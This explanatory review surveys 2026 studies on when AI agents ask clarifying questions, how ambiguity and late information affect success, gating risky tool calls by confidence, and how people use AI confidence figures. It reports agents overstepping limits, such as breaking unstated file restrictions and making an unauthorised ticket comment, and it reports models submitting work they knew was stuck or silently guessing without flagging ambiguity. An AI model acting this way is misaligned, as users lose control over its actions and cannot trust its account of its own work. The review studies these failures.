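With full information, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5% to 39%. The scoring is strict, because a model fails a task if it leaves even one gap unfilled. For example, a model with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would fill all four only 14% of the time in one attempt.

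The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed a gap and worked confidently from wrong assumptions, which is a failure of monitoring. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed a gap but didn't act on it, which is a failure of control. In 45% of cases in one of the three failure categories, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

Agents ask less when an ambiguity is harder to spot. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models office tasks such as forwarding Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice had sent two with that subject. It instructed them to ask if a request was ambiguous, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous cases, ranging from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate was 10.6% when the item stood largely alone and 76.1% when it belonged to something like an email thread or a recurring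 series.

A wrong guess can produce results that look exactly like good work. In *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build a model that predicts a "value", but the data had two equally plausible value columns. Five agents chose the wrong column on 39% to 63% of the tasks, about what random guessing would give, and never mentioned the ambiguity.

The software around a model also affects how often it asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four agent programs on tasks with something unclear or missing. Agents in NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three programs. An operator may be able to change how often an agent asks without changing the model.

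Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents asked would have raised their success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when a restriction was missing, such as which files were off limits. Agents rarely asked about restrictions, and they finished 77.5% of those tasks while breaking the unstated rule every time. The test is somewhat unfair, since an agent has little reason to ask about a rule nobody has mentioned.

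### Needless questions and late ones

Agents also ask about things users have already told them. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% a requirement already stated, and 23% no requirement at all. Some of the repetition was reasonable, because some users had asked to review an action first, and the agents mostly asked them for confirmation. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked questions in more than 5% of cases.

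Under the usual scoring, a useful question about a two-way ambiguity gains 2 points and a needless one loses 0.5, so one useful question offsets four needless ones. If 24% of questions were useful, or about three needless ones for each useful one, asking would be just about worthwhile as long as the agents always used the answers. But on the information tasks, agents that asked about an omitted requirement met it in only 10 of 33 cases, which would make asking a net loss.

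Changing an agent's instructions mostly trades unnecessary questions for silent guesses, or the reverse. Stoisser and colleagues let agents ask one question before starting a task, and the answer recovered much of the performance lost to ambiguity. But prompts that encouraged questions also led agents to ask them on clear tasks, and when prompts discouraged questions, agents went back to guessing without asking. No combination of model and prompt avoided both mistakes.

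Training can do better. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. Without the final reward, asking a question increases the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being about a real gap. After training, the model asked about more of the gaps, and a larger share of its questions were relevant. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

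In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a small model trained to ask about programming tasks matched GPT-5's results with 41% fewer questions. Performance often levelled off or fell when agents asked more questions.

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of a task's description and supplied it at a set point during the work. The table shows the share of short tool-use tasks from a benchmark that agents solved at least once in three attempts.

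| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The groups were small, with 5 to 28 combinations of model and task, but the drop for goals was steep. Telling the agent about an input near the end of the task was worse than never telling it, presumably because the agent then disrupted nearly finished work.

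Gulati and colleagues let models decide when to ask questions during office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, but every task lacked some information, so 52% isn't obviously too much. The clearer problem is that its questions about goals came too late.

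Asking everything at the start wouldn't solve this. When Trinh and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent should probably settle the goal before it begins and ask about details as they come up.

### Tool calls that could do damage

A user can ignore a wrong answer but may be unable to undo a wrong action. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a command to delete the whole file system when the user wants to delete a file called slash.txt. Before any software runs a proposed tool call, the paper's method, MICE, estimates the chance that the call is correct.

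MICE extracts what the model would have written at each layer and measures how closely each version resembles the final call. A small classifier combines these similarities with the call's token probability. Token probability remained the most important input to the trained classifiers. They showed no clear pattern to support the idea behind the method, that a call deserves more trust if it takes shape gradually than if it changes abruptly in the last few layers.

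The software then uses the earlier rule for abstaining to decide whether to run the call. Subramani and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong call at 1/9, 1 and 9 points, which gives thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%.

At the highest penalty, software that relied on raw token probabilities lost between 0.32 and 1.53 points per proposed call, depending on which of three small Llama models wrote the calls. With MICE, it gained 0.01 to 0.02 points. Recalibrated token probabilities scored zero, the same as never running a call, so nearly all the benefit came from blocking calls. Judging by the scores at the lowest penalty, about 42% of Llama3-8B's calls were right, so running only those calls would have earned about 0.42 points per proposed call. With tools that its classifier hadn't seen in training, MICE did no better than recalibrated token probabilities.

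When a wrong call could do serious damage, the safest course with a weak signal is to ask a person, and that may not take many questions. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls that agents make through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Confirming each of those would mean one question per 125 calls. (Claude made these classifications from single calls, with little view of the systems around them.)

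Even perfect confidence estimates wouldn't catch every harmful action, because an agent can correctly do something it has no permission to do. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents given unambiguous tasks made an unauthorised change in 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal. In an example from the paper, an agent replies to a customer as instructed, then also comments on an internal ticket. Limiting which records the agent can change would prevent this, however confident the agent is.

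### What people do with the signal

Showing a person the model's confidence helps only if the person uses it to tell good answers from bad. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence figures with explanations. Students solved ten hard problems, either visual puzzles or logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They saw an AI's answer to each problem, and the researchers chose the problems so that six of the ten answers were right.

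| Problems | Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
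| LSAT | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people corrected more than twice as many of the AI's mistakes when they saw probabilities as when they saw explanations. But each group had only 20 people, and the differences in correction across the groups were not statistically significant (p = .055). The probabilities and explanations also came from different AI systems, which may explain part of the gap.

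On the LSAT questions, people given language-model explanations did significantly better than those given other kinds of help, and only they beat the AI's own 60%. The probabilities may have done badly because they were often very high even for wrong answers. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected, so they were far weaker than the checker that passes one wrong answer in ten.

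Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an earlier test, Cohen and colleagues gave 27 students the AI's help in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy on the puzzles from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

Two other experiments suggest that a confidence figure may affect how confident people feel more than what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and the type of explanation made no difference. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations pointing to specific evidence in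 the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

A simple rule may use the probabilities better than people do. Cohen and colleagues took the answers of the puzzle group that saw probabilities and calculated how accurate they would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was far enough ahead of the next, and kept the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, though they calculated this afterwards on the same data and didn't test the rule on new people. The rule would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes, 31.2% instead of 37.5%. Accuracy would still have risen because people would have overruled the AI less often when it was right, which would have raised agreement with its right answers from 75.8% to 95.0%.
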